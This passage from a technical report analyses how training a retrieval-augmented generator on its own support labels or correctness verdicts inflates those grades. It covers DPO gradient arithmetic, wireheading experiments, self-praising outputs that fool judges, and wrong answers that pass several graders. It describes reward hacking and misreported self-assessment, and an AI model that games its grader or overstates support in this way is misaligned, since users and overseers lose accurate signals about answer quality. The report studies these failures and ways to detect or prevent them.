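| Gap | 0.20 | 0.588 |

The 95% confidence interval for the final gap is 0.506 to 0.669, and fresh sets of candidates gave similar results. Some of the gap's growth is automatic, because the judge is more likely to accept at least one program out of 16 than a single program. The real pass rate is more informative, and it rose by two percentage points when the model's own verdict was used to choose among 16 programs instead of taking just one.

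The verdicts did carry some information. In a separate audit on these problems, the model accepted about 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. A likely explanation is that its verdicts separated easy problems from hard ones better than they separated good programs from bad ones within a problem. On an easy problem most candidates already work, and on a hard one there may be no working program to pick. If support labels behave the same way, decent accuracy across many questions could overstate their value for choosing among answers to one question.

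Other judges gave different gaps on the same 1,920 programs. The gap was 0.378 for the larger Qwen3-8B and 0.522 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was −0.106 under a strict instruction, where the model rejected too much, and 0.722 under a lenient one. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge and its prompt, so the 0.588 gap can't be assumed to hold for other systems. Zhou also found that larger judges did better if they had to solve the problem before judging.

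Judging code is an imperfect stand-in for judging support. A model judging a program has to work out how it will behave on inputs the model can't see, whereas a model judging support has the sentence and the passage in front of it. That should be easier, and could make the gap smaller. Self-RAG's generator was also trained in this kind of grading, while Zhou prompted a general model. But the same failure would be harder to detect in a RAG system, because people often disagree about partial support, while unit tests give a fairly definite answer. Zhou's result makes it plausible that choosing answers by support label can raise the label without raising support, though it doesn't show by how much.

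### Selection without learning

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that neither selection nor training is safer in general. The paper reports no new experiments on language models, but the argument is sound. Selection leaves the model unchanged, but picking the best-scoring of $n$ samples can still exploit a grader's mistake in a single call.

There is a limit to how far selection can shift a model's outputs. By a result that Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues, the shift, measured as KL divergence, is at most

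$$
\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}
$$

or about 0.81 for five samples and 1.40 for ten. The bound assumes repeated draws from one distribution, so it doesn't apply directly to Self-RAG, where each candidate has its own passage. And a small shift can still do plenty of harm if the mistake is already common. In a worked example with five possible outputs, Wahi gave the top score to a rare bad one. True quality rose from 0.31 to about 0.68 as $n$ increased, then fell towards 0.10 as the bad output began to turn up in the samples. When the grader instead overrated the most common output, quality fell from the start.

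Selection alone does not change the generator, so a developer can undo it by switching it off. But developers often reuse selected answers as training data. If an unsupported answer was selected because of one mistaken label, the generator is then trained to imitate it.

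## How training can raise the grade without improving the answer

If a self-grading generator's support label is used to choose which of its answers go back into its training data, one round of ordinary fine-tuning can make the label useless, even while the answers improve.

### Fine-tuning on approved answers

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, 600 of which are supported by their passages. It labels 90% of the supported answers and 20% of the unsupported ones "fully supported". A developer keeps only the answers with that label, which leaves 540 supported answers and 80 unsupported ones. The share of supported answers rises from 60% to 87%, so the kept set is a better source of answers than the original batch.

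The kept set is useless as a source of labels, because all 620 examples are labelled "fully supported". Next-token training favours whatever predicts the label best, and the generator can predict this one perfectly by writing it after every answer, without looking at the passage. The filter removed the 320 examples in which an unsupported answer was labelled correctly. A generator that fits the kept set closely will mark every answer as fully supported, raising its false-support rate from 20% to 100%.

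What this does to users depends on how much the answers improve:

| | Before | After, if new answers match the kept set | After, if answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with support | 60% | 87% | 60% |
| Answers marked "fully supported" | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Marked answers that have support | 87% | 87% | 60% |
| False-support rate | 20% | 100% | 100% |

In the better case, users lose very little, because a marked answer is as trustworthy as before and more answers are marked. But fine-tuning can't supply a passage that the search failed to find. On questions without good evidence, the generator will probably keep writing unsupported answers, and those are the questions where an accurate "no support" grade was most useful. The true result should fall between the last two columns, and closer to the last one when the search performs poorly.

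Repeating the process gains nothing. In the second round every answer has the favourable mark, so the filter removes none of them.

The full collapse happens only if the generator fits the kept answers closely and trains on no other examples of the label. Suppose the developer mixes the 620 kept answers with 620 ordinary ones labeled by a critic with the same error rates. About 40% of the unsupported answers in the mixture are then marked "fully supported", so a generator that fits the mixture would have a false-support rate of about 40% instead of 100%. Another option is to keep the poor answers and their poor grades. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a method in which a model scores each of its answers from 0 to 5 and then trains on the answers with their scores attached. If the low-scoring answers stay in, the model still trains on examples of low scores,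 though it learns its own standards and any mistakes in them.

### What preference pairs do to the label

Based on a small model of the label, preference training does not seem safer, even though it shows the generator unsupported answers as the rejected half of each pair.

Leave out "partially supported", so that the generator chooses between "fully supported" and "no support". The log-odds of a label are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and they are zero when the two are equally likely. Let the log-odds of "fully supported" be

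$$
b + k \ \text{ for supported text}, \qquad b - k \ \text{ for unsupported text.}
$$

Here $b$ is the generator's general leniency, and $k$ is how well it distinguishes the two kinds of text. In the filtering example, $b \approx 0.41$ and $k \approx 1.79$. Grade inflation raises $b$. When $k$ falls to zero, the label no longer depends on the evidence.

Now take a pair in which both labels are honest. The chosen output is a supported answer with the label "fully supported", and the rejected output is an unsupported answer with the label "no support". DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Apart from constants set by the frozen reference model, the labels contribute

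$$
M = \log \sigma(b + k) - \log \sigma(k - b)
$$

to that difference, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gradients are

$$
\frac{\partial M}{\partial b} = \sigma(-b-k) + \sigma(b-k), \qquad
\frac{\partial M}{\partial k} = \sigma(-b-k) - \sigma(b-k).
$$

Both terms in the first gradient are positive, so this kind of pair always makes the generator more lenient. One term comes from the chosen output, where training makes a correct "fully supported" more likely. The other comes from the rejected output, which DPO makes less likely as a whole, including its correct "no support". That makes the only other label, a false "fully supported", more likely.

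The two terms push $k$ in opposite directions and cancel when $b$ is zero. When $b$ is positive, the rejected output has the larger effect, so $k$ falls. A harsh generator, with negative $b$, would get better at telling the texts apart until $b$ rose to zero.

For the label in the example, the gradient is 0.30 on $b$ and −0.10 on $k$. If training raised $b$ by 1 and left $k$ unchanged, the share of supported answers graded "fully supported" would rise from 90% to 96%, and the false-support rate would rise from 20% to 40%. Across all answers, the share graded "fully supported" would rise from 62% to 74%, even though the answers themselves would be the same.

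The training push on the log-odds of labeling unsupported text as supported equals the current false-support rate. These log-odds therefore rise very slowly at first if the model mislabels 1% of unsupported text, but twenty times as fast if it mislabels 20%, and the rise speeds up as the error rate grows. DPO partly limits this because a pair loses influence as the gap between its two outputs widens, but that reduction depends on the gap, not on whether the label is still accurate.

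Different pairs have different effects:

| Chosen output | Rejected output | Leniency $b$ | Discrimination $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| supported, marked "fully" | unsupported, marked "no support" | rises | falls once $b$ is positive |
| unsupported, marked "fully" | unsupported, marked "no support" | rises | falls |
| supported, marked "fully" | unsupported, marked "fully" | falls if $k$ is positive | rises |

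The second row shows what happens when the generator's own label selects the wrong winner. The third row is a pair that only an outside check could have picked, since the generator gave both answers the same label. The gradient on $k$ for this pair is $\sigma(-b-k) + \sigma(k-b)$, which is always positive, so the label improves.

An outside check isn't a complete remedy, though. If it picks the supported answer in the first row, training still lowers the probability of the accurate "no support" label along with that of the rejected answer, just as it would if the generator had picked the pair itself. But if the generator samples its own labels and the outside check judges only the answer text, the pushes on the label across all the rows cancel on average at the start of training, because the average gradient of a model's log-probability over its own samples is zero. This balance breaks when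 the label helps decide which pairs go into training. A developer who keeps only the pairs marked "fully supported" on one side and "no support" on the other, perhaps because they look cleaner, keeps the first two rows and discards the third.

This calculation uses a very simple model. The model has one leniency setting for all text, whereas a real network could become lenient about some subjects and not others. It also treats the answers as fixed, but DPO could lower its loss by changing the answers while hardly changing the label. The calculation shows which way the label moves but not how far.

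There is some reason to expect training to change the label, because one label can affect an output's log-probability as much as many words can. Raising a label's probability from 10% to 90% adds about 2.2 to the log-probability, as much as making each of twenty words 12% more likely. The same few labels also appear in every training pair, while the words vary, so small changes to a label's probability add up.

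### Leaving the label out of the loss

One precaution is to mask the label by computing the loss only on the answer's tokens. The DPO formula then uses only the first part of the log-probability, $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$. This is easy to do, and Self-RAG's training masks the retrieved passages in the same way.

In the filtering example, masking lets the generator learn from the 620 better answers without also learning to mark everything as fully supported. If its error rates on new answers stay at 10% and 20%, 97% of the answers it marks as fully supported will have support, compared with 87% before.

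That is the optimistic case because it assumes the label's errors are random. The kept set contains 80 unsupported answers that the label wrongly passed. If those errors are systematic, a generator that imitates the 80 will write more unsupported answers that its label wrongly passes, and the figure will stay near 87%. Masking doesn't keep the label fixed, because the same network weights produce both the label and the answer, so changing them for one can change the other.

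*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) is a precedent for training on selected tokens. The method first uses DPO to train a small scoring model on part of the preference data, then trains the main model only on the tokens that score highest in chosen outputs and lowest in rejected ones. It would be a poor way to protect a support label, because if the pairs had been selected using the generator's own label, the label token would be the best clue to which output won, and the method would probably concentrate the training on it. A developer who wants to mask labels should specify the label tokens explicitly.

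Masking also removes the useful pressure described in the third row of the table. *ReGRPO* (2026) instead trains on self-assessment, in agents that use software tools. When a step fails, the agent writes a diagnosis before trying again, and the training algorithm includes that diagnosis in the text it optimises. The training signal comes from comparing recoveries with nearby failures, so training favours diagnoses that accompany successful recoveries. Leaving self-assessment in the loss is reasonable when the reward depends on something the assessment can't determine by itself.

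### A conflict of interest without intent

A conflict of interest usually means that someone stands to gain from a judgement they're supposed to make impartially. The same structure can cause trouble in a language model even if the model doesn't want anything. In this report, a self-grading generator has a conflict of interest when its label can affect its reward independently of the evidence. Training then reinforces grading errors in the direction that raises the reward.

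Among the 1,000 answers, the generator's label wrongly failed 60 supported answers and wrongly passed 80 unsupported ones. The filter discarded all 60 harsh mistakes and kept all 80 lenient ones. The generator had made both kinds of mistake before filtering, with no intent to deceive.

Causal influence diagrams make the idea of a path precise. These are graphs with nodes for an agent's decision, for the things that decision can affect and for the reward, joined by arrows from cause to effect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used them to define an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when influencing some variable $X$ is a means of getting reward. Formally, there is such an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some decision $d$,

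$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}^D\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U \mid \text{pa}^D\big],
$$

where $U$ is the reward and $\text{pa}^D$ is what the agent knows when it decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the reward it would get if $X$ took the value that $d$ would give it while everything else stayed as it was. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward.

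The main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system can increase its reward by changing the user's opinions. The proposed fix is to reward the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. The system can still change opinions, but doing so no longer increases its reward.

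For a RAG generator, the decision is the whole output, answer and label together:

| What sets the reward | Path from output to reward |
|---|---|
| The generator's own label | output → label → reward |
| An outside check of the answer | output → answer → support in the passage → check → reward |

The first path does not include the passage. In the second design, the label does not affect the reward, so the generator cannot raise its reward by changing the label. A third design rewards accurate labels. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and grades mathematical proofs, is rewarded this way for its self-assessments. The label still affects the reward in this design, but the reward for a given label depends on the quality of the work it describes.

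A model can earn a reward without using the evidence even when there is no written grade. Some methods reward a model for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) points out that a model could earn full reward on every mathematics problem by always answering "0".

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) notes that one of these diagrams can show that an incentive is absent but never that it is present, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is, or whether training will find the behaviour that earns more reward. The paper leaves open whether an agent would need advanced reasoning to exploit such a path. The definition also leaves out side effects, so a label with no path to the reward could still drift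 because it shares weights with the answer.

### An experiment with self-assigned grades

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) directly tested a similar conflict of interest. Wireheading means manipulating how reward is measured instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. The name comes from experiments in which rats kept pressing a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes.

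The paper opens with a proof. It separates the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on what gets observed. It then makes three assumptions:

- Some manipulating action always produces the maximum observed reward of 1.
- Honest work on the task earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is always available.

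Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, with future rewards discounted. Under these assumptions, the manipulating action $a_w$ beats any honest action by a fixed margin:

$$
Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \ \geq\ 1 - r_{\text{task}} \ >\ 0.
$$

Manipulation earns a reward of 1 now and leaves the agent free to earn 1 at every later step. An honest action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now, and at most 1 at each later step. So however much weight the agent gives to the future, the honest action's total reward is lower by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$.

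The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. It describes what an optimal agent would do, but doesn't establish whether a language model in ordinary training will learn to do the same. When the reward equals the grade, nonsense with a perfect grade earns as much as a perfect answer with a perfect grade. The lemma therefore implies that the answer's quality stops mattering to the reward, not that the answer will be bad.

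To see what training does in practice, Africa and Ting took two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave them three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each model trained under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | an external score |
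| Honest | yes | an external score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The last two use the same prompt, which has the model answer and then grade its answer between 0 and 1. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of rewarding the grade. Training ran for 500 rounds over 100 examples with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method that makes an output more likely when its reward is above a running average. The update covered both the answer and the grade, without masking either.

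On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05. In the Control condition, where the reward was external, the external score reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average external score. It was about 0.92 for Selfgrade summaries, 0.55 for Honest summaries and 0.20 for Selfgrade sentiment. In the Honest condition, inflation on sentiment and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

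The 0.92 is less impressive than it looks because the external score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good sentence that uses different words can score badly, and even the model trained directly on ROUGE reached only about 0.20. If a model grades a decent summary 0.7 and its ROUGE score is 0.2, much of the gap may come from the difference between the two scales.

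The scale problem affects the Honest summaries too, so the difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is better evidence. Higher grades explain only part of that difference. If the Honest model scored about 0.20, like the Control model, then roughly 0.22 of the difference comes from a higher grade and 0.15 from a worse summary.

The sentiment result is smaller but easier to interpret, because each review in this dataset has a definite label and the Honest models showed no inflation on it. The inflation of 0.20 therefore probably comes from rewarding the grade.

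Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because honest work is rewarded less reliably on ambiguous tasks. A simpler explanation may be that lower scores leave more room for inflation. Once a model gives itself nearly full marks on everything, the gap between its grade and its score is about one minus the score, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grade by more than 0.20.

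A model can inflate its grades and still answer fairly well. On the arithmetic task, Mistral overstated its grades in the Selfgrade condition but still got about 75% of its sums right, while Llama mostly stopped doing the task.

The experiment is the closest published match to self-assigned support labels, but its models graded general quality instead of support from a retrieved passage. The grade was also the whole reward, whereas a developer would more likely use a support label to filter data or choose pairs, which puts less direct pressure on the label. Finally, the models gave the grade as a number when prompted, without training on thousands of critic-labelled examples like those used to train Self-RAG's generator to grade. That training might make the label harder for further training to change.

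The results also don't show how much of the rise came from more lenient grading and how much from grader exploitation. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that graders may become more permissive with no gain in capability, and another survey, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), recommends scoring saved versions of a system with different versions of its grader to separate the two effects. In the Selfgrade runs, more lenient grading seems likelier to explain most of the rise, because any text at all could get full marks.

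Africa and Ting caution that more capable models may inflate their grades even when training doesn't reward high grades, for instance because the grades influence whether people deploy them. They have said outside the paper that they don't think the problem is large at present, since developers usually curate self-evaluation data before training on it. They expect it to matter more if models start to train continuously without supervision. How reassuring this is depends on how the data is curated. People or independent tests can catch inflated grades, but choosing data by the model's own grade is the same filter described at the start of this section.

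### Self-graders that kept working

Rewarding a model with its own grades doesn't always ruin the grading. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) used Qwen3-32B, an open model, both to answer health questions and to grade the answers against written criteria. The grader changed as the model trained, so its grades could have become inflated. Yet the trained model beat the baseline, scoring up to 0.500 on the hard part of the HealthBench benchmark, and did better than the original model on 82.5% of the samples. GPT-4.1 did the final scoring, so the gain wasn't just in the model's own grades. The team also reports that the model did not get worse at grading.

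Two features of the design probably helped. The written criteria gave the grader something more definite to check than a general impression. The team also did not explicitly train the grading, so the reward improved the answers without directly pushing up the grades, which resembles the effect of a masked label. However, the responses also got longer, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a list of criteria, so some of the gain may be due to length.

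Self-assessment can improve even when it is part of the optimised text, provided the reward comes from elsewhere. *S$^2$R* (2025) trained models to check and correct their own mathematics. After reinforcement learning based on whether the final answer was right, the models caught a larger share of their wrong answers and were right more often when they declared an answer correct. The first gain is the mathematical counterpart of a lower false-support rate. A model that wrongly declares its answer correct loses the reward, because the wrong answer stands. *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, 2025) similarly used rule-based signals to improve models' judgement of their own answers, and reported results comparable to those of systems with an external reward model.

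Checking answers is easy in mathematics, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one. In a RAG system, the developer has to rely on people or another model to judge whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and both make errors.

### Later training of reflection-token models

No published work appears to have applied preference training to a generator with Self-RAG's reflection tokens and then measured whether its support labels were still accurate. The closest studies either train such labels in other ways or apply preference training to a RAG generator without them.

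*Open-RAG* (2024) adapted Self-RAG's approach to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and replaced IsSup with a Grounding token. For every question and answer, the team made four training examples with different reflection tokens, taken from known answers or from a critic model. Varying the tokens for one question should show the generator more contrasts than a training set filtered for good grades. But the generator still learns by imitating labels supplied from outside, with no reward for a favourable one.

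*Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) describes Self-BioRAG, a version of Self-RAG retrained for medicine. The team found Self-RAG's original critic unsuitable for biomedical text, so they collected new GPT-4 verdicts on 5,000 examples, trained another critic and used it to annotate 120,000 instructions. When someone fine-tunes a self-grading generator in a new field, the old critic may not transfer, and reusing it would add its errors to the new training data even before any reward distorts the label.

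*PA-RAG* (2024) uses DPO on a RAG generator, in separate stages for completeness, robustness and citation quality. To make rejected answers for the completeness stage, it removed some of the useful documents from the prompt and kept the resulting incomplete answers. If the generator had also written support labels, this stage would probably have changed them little. An incomplete answer can be fully supported, so both answers in a pair would often have the same label on similar text. DPO would raise that label's probability in the preferred answer and lower it in the rejected one, and the two effects would nearly cancel. Pairs that contrast supported with unsupported answers affect the labels much more.

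*EvidenceRL* (2026) trained on that contrast, using a measured grounding score instead of a label from the generator. It compared two methods on a diagnosis task with Llama-3.2-3B. The first, a form of DPO, used the best-grounded answers from several models as chosen outputs and the worst-grounded as rejected ones. The second, GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question and rewards the better ones. In this case, the reward combined grounding and correctness.

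| | Before training | DPO variant | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported by the evidence | 31.8% | 37.9% | 61.6% |
| Diagnostic accuracy (F1 over the top three diagnoses) | 37.0 | 38.7 | 54.5 |

Training for support can therefore improve the answers a good deal when the reward comes from a measurement of the answer itself. The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than DPO in general, because the two methods used different answers for training and GRPO's reward also included correctness. The experiment also couldn't show whether a support label would have reflected the improvement, because the model didn't write one.

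## How training can make unsupported answers pass the grader

Masking the support label, or grading with a separate frozen model, stops training from directly influencing the grade. But training still changes the answers, so the model can learn to exploit the grader. The clearest measurements of this exploitation come from school arithmetic problems.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

Besides the code experiment, in which a model chose among its own programs, Zhou also trained models on their own verdicts. The main run used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It then scored each answer for correctness in a separate prompt, without seeing the correct answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. Zhou paired a passing answer with a failing answer to the same question and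 used DPO to make the model more likely to produce the passing one.

The pairs contained only answers, so DPO never trained on a verdict. In that respect the design resembles a masked support label.

Zhou also made the model answer in a short fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off. This kept accuracy near 20%, although the same model solves 93% of these problems in another setting. To measure accuracy, Zhou checked whether each final answer exactly matched the dataset's reference answer. This check was hidden from the judge and was not used in the reward.

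| 1,319 test problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passed | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Gap | 50.7 points | 73.5 points |

The figures after training are averages over three runs. The judge was already very lenient before training, so training accounts for only about 23 points of the final gap. When Zhou extended training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

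The judge's error rates before training explain why the answers didn't improve. It passed 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. At those rates, about 72% of passing answers and 97% of failing ones are wrong. Most pairs therefore compare two wrong answers, and DPO could teach the model little from them except which wrong answers the judge accepts.

To separate changes in the answers from changes in the judge, Zhou also froze the original judge and gave it each model's answers to 128 test questions, from before and after training. The share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B model and from 60% to 89% for the 14B model. Since the judge was the same both times, the increase must have come from changes in the answers. The wrong answers it passed after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was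 wrong.

Zhou also repeated the training with exact match as the reward, keeping the algorithm and data the same. The gap moved by less than one point and accuracy rose by about three. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the reward, not from DPO itself.

### The gap and its ceiling

The gap between the pass rate and the true rate follows from the earlier formula for favourable labels, $s(1-m) + (1-s)e$. Here $s$ is the share of answers that are correct (or, for a support grader, supported), $m$ the rate of wrong fails and $e$ the rate of wrong passes. Subtracting $s$ gives

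$$
\text{gap} = (1-s)\,e - s\,m
$$

The gap is the share of bad answers, $1 - s$, times the false-positive rate $e$, minus the share of good answers, $s$, times the false-negative rate $m$. Since $e$ can't exceed 1 and $m$ can't fall below 0, the gap is at most $1 - s$.

The ceiling that Zhou presents as a testable prediction is mostly arithmetic, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. It predicts something testable only if training leaves accuracy unchanged, so that the ceiling can be calculated in advance. The more useful finding is how close each run came to the ceiling.

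| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not given |

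Training on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, produced no inflation. The gap was also small with written reasoning (chain of thought), mainly because there were few wrong answers to pass. The judge in that run still passed more than half of them, so users could not rely on the grade to find wrong answers.

Training can inflate a RAG generator's grounding grade by at most the share of its statements that lack support. This limit is low when the search finds good evidence and close to 100 points when it finds nothing, so an average over both kinds of question can look acceptable even though the grade has failed on the second kind.

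A strict judge also limits the inflation. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers, it initially passed only 13% of the wrong ones, and the inflation was weaker than Qwen's.

The random seed can also affect whether training inflates the pass rate. Zhou ran the whole procedure five times with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the seed. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with accuracy unchanged. In the other two it fell slightly, and the judge accepted wrong answers no more often than before. A developer who trains once and finds no inflation may have had a lucky run. The inflated Gemma runs also produced longer outputs, whereas Qwen's accepted wrong answers had become shorter, so length alone would be a poor warning sign.

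### Errors that fool other judges

Zhou tested whether the model had learned only the quirks of its own judge by having judges that took no part in the training grade the Qwen3-4B answers. If it had, these other judges would catch the errors.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before | Wrong answers passed, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
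| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the Llama run, where false passes rose least of the three. But Llama also became worse at recognising correct answers. The published rates imply that it passed 75% of them before training and 65% afterwards.

Requiring judges from all three families to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers. All three judges newly accepted 255 of them, and for 117 of those, no judge had accepted the model's answer to the same question before training.

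Putting the three judges into the reward raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three from 41% to 73%. The share that passed Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%. Separate weights alone therefore don't make a grader reliable. Making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's helped far more than adding judges.

### Why accepted errors can spread

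Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when errors of this kind gain ground. Their model has a fixed verifier that passes every correct response and some wrong ones, and a generator whose weights move smoothly in whatever direction raises the pass rate. Let $q$ be the share of passing responses that are wrong. Let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the directions in weight space (gradients of log-probability) that make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. Then $q$ grows exactly when

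$$
(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0
$$

The first term is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For instance, a RAG generator might learn to stay close to the passage's subject. That would turn some rejected answers into supported ones, but on-topic claims that aren't in the passage could increase even faster.

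The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because errors that make up more of the passing text also account for more of the reward. In Zhou's experiment, $q$ began at about 72%. The first term can be negative and outweigh the second, so errors don't always spread, and the balance between the two terms can change during training.

Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record, meaning the prompts, responses, verdicts and everything computed from them, looks the same whether the verifier's passes are all correct or some are wrong. This is a worst-case result because it allows any passing response to be an error. A person who compares a response with its passage adds knowledge that isn't in the verdicts, as Zhou's hidden check did. But a rising pass rate alone is not evidence of better answers.

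### Early gains and late collapse

Training a model on its own verdicts about its work can also produce real improvement, at least for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, using as the reward the log-probability that the same model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the real answers for training.

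This is nearly the opposite of Zhou's result, even though the dataset was the same and the models were closely related. A likely reason is that Rentschler and Roberts let their model write full solutions. Their model could raise its reward by solving more problems, while Zhou's had little room to do so.

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward continued to rise but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic and included claims that they were correct, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise among the common ways to exploit language-model judges. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the same collapse.

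Rentschler and Roberts kept accuracy stable by showing the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. They suggest that these prompts anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. An evaluator given the right answer may assign "Yes" a probability near zero when the model's answer is wrong, and the logarithm turns that into a very large penalty.

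For a RAG system, people could similarly check whether the retrieved passages support the answers to a small share of the training questions. The 1% figure may not carry over, because a GSM8K answer is a single number, whereas people often disagree about whether a passage supports a sentence.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with a wider set of rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, such as its confidence or the majority vote among its answers. Their analysis explains both halves. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, the best policy under a majority-vote reward has probability $p^*$, where

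$$
\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}
$$

and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Each update moves part of the way towards $p^*$, and repeated updates push the probability towards 1. Nothing in the equation depends on whether the majority answer is right. Training therefore helps when the model's confident answers are mostly correct and entrenches its mistakes when they aren't.

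Results on individual problems fit this account. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on 25 mathematics problems. In 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In longer runs on a large dataset, nearly every combination of settings led to collapse, and even the most stable runs lasted only about 1,000 steps.

Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. The model stayed closer to its starting point on the small sets, probably because it was learning particular answers instead of a general habit. Briefly adapting a self-grader to a small set of questions may therefore be less risky than training it for a long time on many, though the rewards in these runs came from votes and confidence, not from support labels.

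Changing the grading criteria during training can also delay exploitation of the grader. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. With a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the training reward climbed steadily, but the model's win rate against its original version soon stopped improving. They then had the judge compare stories in pairs and added a new criterion every 100 steps, giving it half the weight. The model kept improving past 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

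This is good evidence that a frozen self-judge can guide training, but the method is better suited to judging stories than to judging whether the evidence supports an answer. A comparison always produces a winner, even when neither answer is supported. Support is also a single criterion, so a developer can't keep replacing it with new ones.

### Graders with the text in view

The judges in the arithmetic experiments had to work out for themselves whether an answer was right. A support grader is given the passage to check against, which should make the gap smaller, as in the comparison with code.

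He and colleagues also tried a task called Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. A valid expression is hard to find but easy to check, and checking it requires no outside information. The model checked its own expressions, and its verdicts became less accurate around training step 200, apparently because it had begun to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of valid expressions rose throughout.

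Comparing two pieces of text is less mechanical than adding numbers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a grader that was also given all the text it had to compare. It received a model's answer to a medical or science question and a list of written criteria, and decided whether the answer met each one. Checking whether an answer contains a required point is much like a support grader's task of checking whether a passage contains a statement.

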